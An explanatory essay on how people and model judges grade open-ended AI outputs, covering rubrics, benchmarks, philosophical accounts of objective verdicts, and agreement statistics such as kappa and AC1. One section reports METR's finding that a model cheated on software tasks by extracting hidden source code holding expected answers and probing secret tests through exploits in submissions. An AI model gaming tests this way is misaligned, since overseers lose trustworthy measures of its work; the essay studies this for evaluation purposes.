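# Grading open-ended AI outputs: when verdicts by people and models are reliable and objective

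## What is graded, who grades it and how

Grading an AI model's output means giving it a verdict: a score, a pass or fail, or a preference for one output over another. A computer program can do this when someone has set the right answer in advance. But essays, legal memos, medical advice, research reports and proofs in ordinary prose have no answer key, so a person or another model has to read them and decide how good they are. That person or model is the grader, and the stated basis for the verdict is the standard.

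An output is open-ended when nobody can list all the acceptable answers in advance. Nagl (2026) defines an open-text legal answer in much the same way in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade law exams. Length has little to do with whether an output is open-ended, since a forty-page calculation may end in one number that anyone can check, while two sentences of advice to a patient may be right in many different wordings.

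### What a program can check

The simplest check is an exact match, in which a program tests whether the model's output is identical to a stored correct answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends this in its documentation for tasks with clear-cut categories, and gives the example of 1,000 tweets whose sentiment people have already labelled. The comparison requires no judgement, but the labelling does, and readers can disagree about the sentiment of a sarcastic tweet.

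Computer code allows a more flexible check. A unit test is a short program that runs the submitted code and checks the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) built from reported problems in Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Thousands of different programs could do that, and nobody has to list them, because the tests check only what the program does. Formal proof checkers such as Lean work similarly. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and the checker verifies mechanically that each step follows by the permitted rules. It will accept a valid proof even if no mathematician had thought of it before.

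Such checks can still go wrong. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that a correct solution can fail if the task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one location. A proof checker certifies the formal statement, which may not express the theorem its author had in mind.

Often a program can check only part of a piece of work. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer-service model has to process a refund and show empathy for a frustrated customer. A program can check the database record to see whether the money went out, but a grader has to judge whether the model showed empathy.

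*FrontierScience*, a science benchmark from OpenAI (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), includes both kinds of task. Problems in its Olympiad half end in a number, a formula or a short phrase. Those in its Research half should take a scientist at least three to five hours, and a grader awards up to ten points for the reasoning as well as the result. The researchers concede that this second procedure is less objective than checking one expression. Grading the Olympiad half still takes some judgment, because 6.69 and 6.7 may be the same answer, as may two arrangements of one algebraic expression. A model makes that judgment too, with instructions on what counts as equivalent.

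### One medical answer, four forms of grading

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows the clotting of blood, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The model writes a paragraph in reply. The standard for that reply has three criteria, a criterion being one requirement that an output meets or fails:

- the answer says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding;
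- it urges contact with a clinician soon enough;
- it is reassuring in tone.

Exact match doesn't work here, because many different paragraphs would meet all three criteria. Searching for the word "bleeding" doesn't work either, because it would pass a reply that denied any risk of bleeding. So a grader has to judge the reply, in one of four common ways.

The grader may give an overall score, such as 7 out of 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this single answer grading. Its instructions to the grader name some factors to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and leave the weighing to the grader. An overall score is quick to give and suits any question. But two graders who both give a 7 may have had different complaints, one about the tone and the other about the missing urgency.

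A rubric is a written list of criteria with points or levels attached, so readers can see which complaints lowered a score. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is the closest published parallel to the warfarin case. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each item as having a criterion, a number of points that may be positive or negative, and a note of whether the response met the criterion. The final score compares the points earned with the maximum possible, OpenAI explains in a passage quoted in HTN's *openai introduces healthbench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health ai systems* (2025). If warning of the bleeding risk earns five points, mentioning a clinician three and a kind tone two, a kind reply that warns of bleeding but never mentions a clinician gets 7 out of 10.

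Graders can also be given a reference answer, which is a good solution, and asked to decide whether the output matches it. This helps a great deal in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed in only 3 of 20. For medical advice, a reference is less useful because different replies could both be sound. A clinician's reference reply might suggest a different painkiller, for example, while the chatbot suggests ringing the pharmacist first.

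In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two outputs for the same question and says which is better or declares a tie, so nobody has to decide what a score of 7 means. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 15 pairs per question with six models to 435 with thirty. The verdict is also relative, so one of two replies to a patient on warfarin can win even if both leave out the risk of bleeding.

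Real systems mix these forms. Nagl sorts grading methods by who grades and by what the answer is judged against: nothing, a reference, general criteria, task-specific criteria, or another answer. Nagl adds that a pairwise grader can also use a rubric.

### People and model judges

Human graders fall roughly into crowd workers, users and domain experts. Crowd workers do small paid tasks online and usually have no special knowledge of the subject. Users grade in passing. On Chatbot Arena, a public platform set up by Zheng and colleagues, a visitor puts one question to two anonymous models, votes for the reply they prefer and then learns which models wrote the replies. The platform collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. It helps that these voters ask what they really want to know, but a visitor who asks about drug interactions may not be able to recognize a dangerous answer.

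Domain experts can notice mistakes, but they are expensive and slow. HealthBench involved 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The term "expert" is sometimes used loosely. The 58 people whom Zheng and colleagues describe as expert-level were mostly graduate students, and the questions ranged from travel writing to physics.

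Experts can save time by writing the standard and having a model apply it. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets them. In FrontierScience, scientists wrote the rubrics and GPT-5 awards the points. A language model used this way is a model judge, and the literature often calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

The usual way to make a model act as a judge is to prompt it. For pairwise comparison, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to be an impartial judge and give it the user's question and the two answers, marking where each answer begins and ends. The model must explain its verdict briefly before giving it. The prompt also tells it not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants, though this instruction does not always work. The model ends with a fixed code for the first answer, the second or a tie,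 so that a program can count the results.

The FrontierScience prompt for research problems gives the judge much less freedom. The judge works through the rubric item by item, explains each decision and adds up the points. Even if it judges the answer right and the rubric wrong, it must "treat the rubric as the gold standard". This keeps the judge's own assessment out of the score, but any mistake in the rubric affects every verdict based on it.

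Some developers train a model specifically for grading. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of model judges, covers these fine-tuned judges as well as reward models, which score each response separately. The response with the higher score is taken as the preferred one. In medicine, most researchers use an off-the-shelf general model. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used judges without any medical specialization.

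### Uses of verdicts

Most readers see verdicts in the form of benchmark results. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored 25% on the research problems of FrontierScience, tied with GPT-5 for the highest score among nine models. That percentage summarizes many separate verdicts, all made by GPT-5, which was itself one of the nine. It also depends on the threshold for success, which was seven points out of ten. A different threshold could change the percentage even if the answers stayed the same.

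Verdicts also guide the choice between models. Anthropic argues that a company with a set of graded tasks can test a new model and switch to it within days, while competitors without one would need weeks. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied model choice for education research in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* They had five models each write a one-sentence interpretation of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers, then had a commercial judging service built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet score all 3,560 sentences. Trained human raters scored 60 of them. From model to model, the judge's scores broadly rose and fell with the human ratings, but the size of the scores differed substantially, and the two often disagreed on individual excerpts whose meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues conclude that a model judge is better at screening out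 weak models than at replacing people. Twelve human-rated sentences per model are too few for a reliable ranking, but they seem enough to support this modest conclusion.

The last use of grades is as a reward in training, which *FairJudge* (2026) mentions alongside evaluation as an established role for model judges. The model under training writes answers, a grader scores or ranks them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the grader favours. The grader's errors therefore affect the model's behaviour as well as its reported results. If the grader overrates soothing replies to the warfarin patient, training will produce a model that soothes too much.

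### MT-Bench and the spread of model judges

The study of model judging dates from June 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published their paper. They had tried the idea in an earlier blog post, and others had tried it too, but by their account nobody had studied it systematically. To compare a model's verdicts with people's, they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers, and 58 human graders cast about 3,000 votes in total.

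GPT-4 and the human graders chose the same answer 85% of the time, and two human graders did so 81% of the time. This is the source of the often repeated claim that a model judge agrees with people in over 80% of cases, as often as people agree with each other. The figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4's choice changed when the two answers swapped places. With ties included and those changed choices counted as ties, GPT-4 matched people in 66% of cases, and people matched each other in 63% to 67%, depending on the turn of the conversation. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the models being compared were closely matched, and nearly always when they were very unequal.

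The method still spread fast. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. They found model judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. Language models read the papers for this count, and they agreed with human readers on whether a paper used a model judge in about 95% of a sample of 110. In healthcare, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. In June 2026 Norman, Rivera and Hughes, in *Reliability without Validity*, called model judging the dominant way of evaluating language models.

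Agreement, which Zheng and colleagues measured, is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same outputs, or how close their verdicts are. Reliability is how little a verdict changes with the grader, the run or the occasion. Validity is whether the verdict reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. For the warfarin reply, that means whether a high score goes to advice that would keep the patient safe.

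## When a verdict is true or false and when it is an opinion

People who call a verdict objective may have any of four things in mind:

- the verdict has a truth value, meaning that it is either true or false;
- its truth does not depend on who grades;
- graders agree on it;
- it is final, and nobody can overturn it.

A verdict can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, "I prefer reply A" can be true or false, because a grader who prefers B and clicks on A by accident has recorded something false. But whether it is true depends entirely on who is speaking.

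Graders can also agree on a verdict that is false. Suppose a model submits a proof, and one step relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. Three graders try the formula from 0 to 20, get a prime every time and pass the proof. All three are wrong, because at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If a fourth tries 40 and fails the proof, she is right even though the other three disagree. Nagl therefore treats agreement with human graders as evidence that a grading method is valid, but not as proof. Coefficients of agreement can't prove validity either, because they only compare verdicts with other verdicts.

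### Final verdicts can be wrong

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book on legal philosophy *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart (1961) uses a game to show that a final ruling can still be wrong. At first the players keep score themselves, applying the scoring rule as honestly as they can, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings nobody may challenge. The players' own counts no longer affect the result, so in one sense the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though he misapplied the rule.

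Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", where the only rule is that the scorer decides. No ruling in that game could be mistaken, whereas a cricket scorer can be wrong because the scoring rule has a core of settled meaning that the scorer isn't free to ignore. Appeals don't remove the risk of error, since they have to end with people who can also be wrong. Players can tolerate some bad rulings, but if they go along with a scorer who ignores the rule most of the time, they are no longer playing cricket.

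Nagl describes an automatic grader in language-model research as a predictor of the grade a person would give. In examination law, a grade applies a stated standard to an answer, and the examiner has to justify it. Hart insists that players who keep their own count are applying the scoring rule unofficially, not predicting the scorer's rulings. Testing a model judge only on how well it predicts human verdicts is therefore close to playing "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer says it is, with the human graders as the scorer. If those graders overlook a dangerous sentence in a medical reply, a model judge that flags it scores lower on the test.

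Some legal theorists find it paradoxical that a ruling can be both valid and false. They ask how a judge's declaration can be mistaken if it makes someone guilty in law. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on legal argument, answers that the judge both ends the dispute between the parties and asserts that the law and the facts support the ruling. The ruling takes effect even if it is wrong, but a party can contest the assertion on appeal. Kristan, in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, objects that the usual view implies a contradiction, namely that it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. Kristan considers three ways to avoid the contradiction and concludes that none of them supports distinguishing finality from infallibility.

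Whatever the answer is for courts, the difficulty seems smaller in grading, where we can separate whether a mark was recorded correctly from whether the answer was marked correctly. If an examiner misapplies the rubric and gives a 7 to an answer that earned a 9, the office is still correct to record a 7 as long as that is the final mark.

### The argument from a stated standard

The argument that a verdict is a matter of fact goes like this:

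1. The text of the output is fixed, so every grader has the same words to read.
2. The criterion has a public meaning, which no grader can change by deciding to.
3. Whether a fixed text meets a requirement with a fixed meaning depends only on the text and the requirement.
4. So the verdict that the text meets the criterion is true or false, whoever gives it.

The conclusion is relative to a standard. "This reply passes" is incomplete without one, just as "the station is two miles away" is incomplete without a starting point. A reply to the warfarin patient might only warn of bleeding. It passes if the standard requires only that warning, and fails if the standard also requires advice to see a clinician. Both verdicts are true because they apply different standards.

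The premise that the text is fixed is the least problematic. Some criteria refer to things outside the text. To decide whether a reply describes a drug's risks accurately, for example, a grader needs to read the reply and know some pharmacology. That makes the verdict harder to reach, but the drug's risks, like the text, don't depend on the grader's opinion.

Public meaning is more doubtful, because most words have borderline cases. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and electric toy cars share only some features of the plain cases, so the rule alone doesn't settle whether it covers them. Hart calls this "open texture". Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but not remove it, because they are also written in general words. The people who made the park rule couldn't foresee every case, so they hadn't decided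 what they wanted in the cases they didn't foresee. They wanted peace and quiet, but they had never weighed it against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. Someone who rules on the toy car has to choose, but the choice needn't be arbitrary, because they can compare the toy with the plain cases and consider what the rule is for.

Borderline cases limit the argument but don't refute it. A bus is clearly a vehicle even if it's unclear whether roller skates are. Similarly, a grader can be plainly right or wrong about many outputs even if the criterion leaves others undecided.

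A rubric writer could try to remove the undecided cases by defining terms precisely, for instance by replacing "soon" with "within 24 hours". Hart warns that fixing a word's meaning in this way decides cases before anyone has looked at them. A strict reader of the 24-hour rule might fail a reply that tells the patient to ring a pharmacist before taking any tablets, because it gives no number of hours, even though ringing then is clearly soon enough.

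Other criteria contain an evaluative word, such as "appropriate" or "clear". Some verdicts on these criteria are still true or false, despite the objection that they express approval, which a word's public meaning can't turn into a fact. Hart discusses a similar standard in law, the requirement that an industry charge a "fair rate". A rate that exploits the public's need for a vital service is plainly unfair, and a rate too low to give anyone a reason to run the service also defeats the purpose. Between those extremes, Hart thinks there is no uniquely correct answer, only reasonable compromises between competing interests. Similarly, a reply that consists of unexplained Latin abbreviations is not clear to a patient, and a grader who says it is has made a mistake.

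Hart also describes two ways the law makes such standards more definite. An expert body can spell out in advance what counts as a fair rate in a given industry, or a court can decide afterwards whether somebody took due care by weighing the harm a precaution would have prevented against the burden of taking it. Grading allows both. A rubric's author can replace "clear" with "a reader without medical training can say what to do next", or a senior grader can rule on disputed replies as they come up. Researchers can test the rewritten criterion on readers, but its meaning is slightly different, since a reply could be easy to act on and still give a muddled explanation.

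The remaining objection concerns the choice of standard, because graders can't learn from the warfarin reply whether tone should matter or how many points to deduct for a missing warning. The argument begins only after somebody has stated a standard, and whoever picks the standard may also settle who wins. But people can have good or bad reasons for their choice. If the purpose is to keep patients safe, a standard that gives three points for warmth and none for urgency is a bad choice, and evidence about patients could show that. Institutions can also restrict the choice. According to Nagl, German examination law does this by forbidding examiners to mark a defensible answer wrong. But when people have different purposes, facts about the text won't decide between those purposes.

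### The argument from disagreement

In the opposing argument, two competent graders read the same reply carefully, under the same instructions, and still disagree. If there were a fact about which verdict is right, one of them would have made a mistake, but neither seems to have. So there is no such fact, and both verdicts are opinions.

Philosophers call this a faultless disagreement. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement*, read to the Aristotelian Society in 2003, defines it as a case where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the question. It seems neither could learn anything that ought to change her mind.

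Yet a short proof appears to show that this is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Either way, one of them has made a mistake. Besides ordinary logic, the proof assumes only that "it is true that p" holds exactly when p does, and that believing something untrue is a mistake.

A realist accepts the proof and says that one of the two women is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this ignores a distinction people constantly rely on. Two people who count different numbers of chairs in a room assume there was an error and count again, but they don't do this when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A milder realist can say that both women formed their beliefs faultlessly, though one belief is false. Kölbel finds that puzzling too, because it implies that a flawless way of judging paintings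 can produce a false belief.

Contextualists say instead that the disagreement is only apparent. On their view, "Matisse is better" means something like "Matisse suits my taste", so both women can be right. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, replies that the women would then disagree no more than two people do when one says "My name is John" and the other says "My name is not John". A contextualist can improve the theory by treating such remarks as claims about a standard of taste that the people in a conversation share. But people also disagree outside conversations. In MacFarlane's example, someone who called fish sticks delicious at the age of ten and now denies it disagrees with his younger self.

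Kölbel and MacFarlane explore relativism, the view that the same proposition can be true relative to one person's perspective or standard of taste and false relative to another's. Under Kölbel's revised principle about mistakes, it is a mistake to believe what is not true in one's own perspective. Olivia and Felicity can then contradict each other without either being at fault.

Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, argues that relativism doesn't allow for faultless disagreement. If a claim is judged by the standard of the person assessing it, Olivia and Felicity must each judge the other mistaken, so their disagreement isn't faultless. If it is judged by the standard of the person making it, they don't really disagree, just as someone in New York who says it is hot doesn't contradict someone in Scotland who says it is cool. MacFarlane, in a later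 discussion of Baghramian and Coliva's *Relativism*, stresses that both parties can accept that only one of them is accurate while differing over which. That makes the disagreement real but gives little support to the claim that nobody is at fault.

The debate remains open. Wright's solution lets truth consist in different things in different subjects, while Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that realists can accommodate disagreements of this kind after all. Graders don't have to wait for the outcome, because they only need to know whether a disagreement gives them a reason to look for an error. Kölbel's examples of chairs and sardines show that the answer varies with the subject. Kölbel agrees that assuming an error is often useful, because it makes people exchange reasons and notice what they had missed, but he denies that it makes sense everywhere.

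Discussion can still be useful when there is no fact to find. MacFarlane allows that people who argue about taste may be trying to establish a common standard. *Disagreement about Taste*, a defence of contextualism, considers the related idea of metalinguistic disagreement, in which people dispute how to use a word. Two graders who argue over whether a reply is "clear" may be disagreeing in this way. If so, what they settle on is a decision about the rubric, and they should record it as one.

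### Why disagreement over a proof proves little

Mathematical proof is a good test for the argument from disagreement, because graders can differ over whether a proof is valid even though there is a fact about it. The fourth grader and her three colleagues disagreed about the proof that used n² + n + 41, and the value at n = 40 settled the matter. MacFarlane notes that in mathematics one side of a disagreement is necessarily inaccurate. So disagreement between graders doesn't show whether there is something to be right about. The argument also needs its other premise, that neither grader has made a mistake, and somebody has to check that in each case.

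Wright uses a restaurant bill to explain what such a check involves. Two diners agree to leave a 12% tip but calculate different amounts. At least one of them has the wrong answer, and at least one has made a mistake in the procedure, by miscalculating or pressing a wrong key. These faults are separate, because someone can make two mistakes that cancel out and still get the right tip, and outside arithmetic a careful person can be unlucky and end up with a false belief. But when a mechanical method can decide the question, as with the bill, a wrong answer always means that someone made a mistake in reaching it.

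Whether a formal proof is valid is a matter of fact. If a grader's verdict on a step differs from that of a checker such as Lean, the grader has made a mistake, unless the checker has a bug. A proof in ordinary prose must first be translated into the checker's language. If the translation passes and keeps the same theorem and steps, the original proof is valid. If it fails, the original may still be valid, because the translator may have been unable to fill a gap that an expert could fill quickly. A checker also can't assess whether a valid proof is elegant, or explained well enough for first-year students. A mark of 5 out of 7 may combine all these judgements. If one grader gives a 5 and another a 6, they could disagree about a fact, a borderline omission or a matter of style, and the marks alone don't show which.

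### Sorting the warfarin criteria

One of the three criteria in the previous section's warfarin example was whether the reply says the combination raises the risk of bleeding. This is a question of fact about the reply, and a grader can usually settle it by pointing to a sentence, though an odd wording such as "the two don't always get on" can be borderline. Whether the combination actually raises the risk is a separate question of fact, and a grader who checks only for the sentence hasn't examined it.

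Whether the reply urges contact with a clinician soon enough is often a borderline judgement. "Call today, before you take any" is soon enough and "Mention it at your next annual check-up" is not, but "Try to see someone this week" could go either way. Part of the doubt is medical, and evidence about how quickly harm can set in would reduce it. The rest comes from the word "enough", because people may accept different amounts of risk to spare a patient an urgent call. Kölbel reports that Wright counts borderline questions about vague words among what he calls quandaries, where people don't know what to say, don't know how to find out, and have no reason to think that finding out is possible. If the doubt about "this week" remains after the medical evidence is in, sending the reply to ten more graders will show which way they lean, but not whether "this week" is soon enough.

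Whether a reply's tone is reassuring is largely a matter of taste. One reader may find "Don't worry, this is a common question" comforting and another may find it patronizing, without either having misread it. A verdict of taste can still be faulty. Kölbel points out that someone who compares two film stars' looks may have forgotten what one of them looked like. A grader who praises a reply's tone after reading only its first line makes the same kind of error.

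Even when a verdict is an opinion, how many people share it is a matter of fact. If 100 patients read the reply and 70 say that it reassured them, then most of them felt reassured. Likewise, in a pairwise comparison, "most raters prefer A" is true or false even if "A is better" is a matter of taste, and anyone can check it by counting the votes. The claim can be false because somebody miscounted, or because the raters who voted were unlike the raters it is about. The votes on Chatbot Arena, for example, show which answers its visitors prefer.

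Such a fact doesn't prove that A is better. Kölbel shows the difference with someone who believes on Monday both that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. On Wednesday, after studying more paintings, he thinks his first belief was false, though he did prefer Matisse on Monday. Raters can likewise regret a vote when they learn, for instance, that the charming reply left out the bleeding, but it is still true that they voted for it.

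### The same runs with three results

Even when a program checks the work, the result can depend heavily on the scoring standard. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies instead of solving the task within the expected limits. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. On another, it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests.

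METR normally scores attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards these attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work) because several informative long tasks are left without any data. If the attempts count as successes, the estimate rises above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

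Most of what went into the time horizon was factual. A program could record whether a submission passed. Whether the model used an exploit to pass is also a fact, but someone has to detect it, and METR says the result depends on detecting exploits as well as on how they are treated. Some attempts may be borderline if the task instructions don't make clear which strategies are off limits. The runs can't settle whether a pass obtained by cheating is a success. That is a choice of standard, and each estimate depends on that choice. About 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and 71 hours with cheating left out can both be reasonable estimates from the same data.

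The choice depends on what the number is for, so it isn't a matter of taste either. Someone who wants to know how often the model will deliver honest work has good reason to count cheating as failure. It is harder to measure what the model is able to do. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underrate the model, while counting it as a success credits it with work it didn't do. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software skills were not far beyond the state of the art.

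### A test for telling verdicts apart

When two graders give different verdicts on the same output, asking a few questions in order will usually show what kind of disagreement it is. The questions build on Kölbel's idea that in a faultless disagreement neither side could learn anything that should change its mind, and on Wright's distinction between a faulty procedure and a wrong answer.

1. **Are they applying the same criterion?** Each grader writes down in one sentence what the output had to do. If the sentences differ, the graders have answered different questions, and someone has to choose a standard before asking who is right.
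2. **Did both grade properly?** Each should have read the whole output and known enough to judge it. A careless verdict may be right by luck, so carelessness is a reason to grade again and not to reverse the verdict.
3. **Could anything show that one of them is wrong?** It might be a sentence in the output, a calculation, a medical source or a formal check. If so, the verdict is a matter of fact, even if nobody has looked yet. The graders should go and look, because a vote or an average can't settle it.
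4. **If not, do they agree on the clear cases?** Show them a stronger and a weaker version of the output. If they agree about "today" and "at your next annual check-up" and differ only over "this week", the case is borderline. Somebody should make a ruling, record it as a ruling and apply it to similar outputs.
5. **Do they simply like different things?** Then the verdict is a matter of taste, and the honest way to report it is to say who preferred what and how many of them there were.

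The third question is worth asking about unanimous verdicts too. The three graders who passed the proof had no disagreement to suggest a mistake, but they would have found the error by trying n = 40.

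## How agreement between graders is measured

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. If two graders pass or fail 100 answers and reach the same verdict on 85, their agreement is 85%. With more than two graders, the usual method is to calculate the share of pairs that agree. If four of five graders pass an answer and one fails it, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so agreement on that answer is 60%.

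Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it's hard to tell what counts as a good figure. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, point out that agreement gets harder to reach as the number of categories grows, so 80% on a five-level scale is a better result than 80% on pass or fail. It's also unrealistic to treat 0% as the score for useless grading, because two graders who work independently will almost never disagree about everything.

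### Why correlation is not agreement

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose one grader gives four essays 2, 4, 5 and 7 out of 10, and another gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the second grader scores every essay three points higher.

The correlation is perfect despite the three-point difference because the calculation starts by subtracting each grader's own average. The averages here are 4.5 and 7.5, and subtracting them leaves both graders with the same four numbers: −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The calculation also divides by each grader's spread, so two graders can correlate perfectly even if one uses twice the range of the other.

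None of this affects how the essays rank, but with a pass mark of 6, the first grader passes one essay and the second passes three.

A milder version appears in a benchmark built from Japan's National Assessment of Academic Ability, which about 900,000 students sat in 2022. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) had two people and GPT-4o grade eleven models' answers to ten open-ended science questions. Across the models, the pass rates the people gave and those GPT-4o gave had a correlation of 0.90. But the pass rates GPT-4o gave were ten percentage points lower on average, and the gap was larger for GPT-5, where the people passed 75% of answers and GPT-4o passed 50%.

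### Agreement beyond chance

If two graders each pass nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for this. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance from two graders who keep their own pass rates but whose verdicts are unrelated. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they do no better than the chance baseline, and negative when they do worse.

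Take the two examiners who agree on 85 answers out of 100, and suppose their verdicts look like this:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 80 | 8 |
| First grader fails | 7 | 5 |

The first grader passes 88 answers and the second passes 87. By chance, both would pass an answer with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766, and both would fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016. That makes pₑ 0.781, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31.

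Suppose the same graders mark a harder exam. They both pass 43 answers and both fail 42, and their disagreements again split 8 and 7. Agreement is still 85%, but the pass rates are now 51% and 50%, so the baseline drops to 0.50 and kappa is 0.70.

| Both pass | Both fail | Disagreements | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 15 | 85% | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 43 | 42 | 15 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

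The last column shows an alternative coefficient that the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for cases like the first row. The two coefficients have the same value when passes and fails are equally common, but differ greatly when nearly everything passes.

The failed answers illustrate what kappa measures. In the first exam, the first grader fails 12 answers, and the second fails only 5 of those. In the second exam, the first grader fails 49, and the second fails 42 of those. If the purpose of grading is to catch bad answers, these graders did much worse on the first exam, but the 85% agreement rate doesn't reflect that. A third grader who passed every answer on the first exam without reading it would match the first grader on 88 answers, three more than the second grader did, but would have a kappa of 0.

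The case against kappa is that it can fall when the graders haven't got any worse. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, considers two graders who are each as accurate on good answers as on bad ones and who make their mistakes independently. How often they agree then doesn't depend on the share of answers that are good. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of answers. But by Gwet's formula, kappa is 0.64 when half the answers are good and 0.25 when 95% are. The tendency for kappa to be low when one verdict is very common is called the prevalence effect.

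### Who defends which coefficient

Gwet argues that kappa overestimates how much agreement comes from luck. On his account, chance agreement occurs only when at least one grader is guessing, and a guess between two categories leads to agreement half the time. He can't observe how often graders guess, so he estimates it from how evenly the verdicts are spread, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. That quantity is 1 when half the answers pass and 0 when all of them do. Half of it gives the baseline for AC1:

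pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

In the first exam p is 0.875, so the baseline is 0.219 and AC1 is 0.81.

As passes become more common, kappa's baseline therefore rises towards 1 while AC1's falls towards 0. This is because kappa's formula treats lopsided verdicts as making agreement by chance more likely, while AC1's treats them as a sign that the graders seldom guess.

AC1 has its own weakness, which is that it can rate a grader who passes everything unread above one who did the work. Against the first grader, the one who passes everything gets an AC1 of 0.86, while the colleague who did the work gets 0.81. Gwet's model doesn't account for such a grader, because it assumes that anyone who isn't guessing is right and that a guess is like a coin toss. Gwet's own example of kappa's failings is also less clear than it seems. Two raters sort 125 people into a common category and a rare one and agree on 94% of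 them, but a coefficient closely related to kappa comes out slightly negative. Gwet takes it as obvious that these raters are reliable, even though none of the seven people placed in the rare category was put there by both raters.

Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cohen's kappa for a different reason. They want to know whether another set of graders would produce the same data, so it shouldn't matter which grader is which. Kappa's baseline depends on how often each grader gives each verdict, so kappa can be higher when one grader is consistently stricter. If all fifteen disagreements in the first exam were answers that the first grader passed and the second failed, kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.35. Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the two graders' verdicts to calculate the baseline, would stay at 0.31. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend Krippendorff's own coefficient, alpha, and Gwet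 likewise recommends one he invented.

Others prefer percent agreement. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) collects students' research proposals and their reviews of each other's work. Two instructors scored every proposal on 36 criteria. Percent agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.79, and alpha was 0.20. The figures for the reviews were 0.89 and 0.13, so the reviews look easier to grade than the proposals by percent agreement but harder by alpha. Zyska and colleagues trust percent agreement more, because on several criteria a single score accounts for over 90% of the verdicts.

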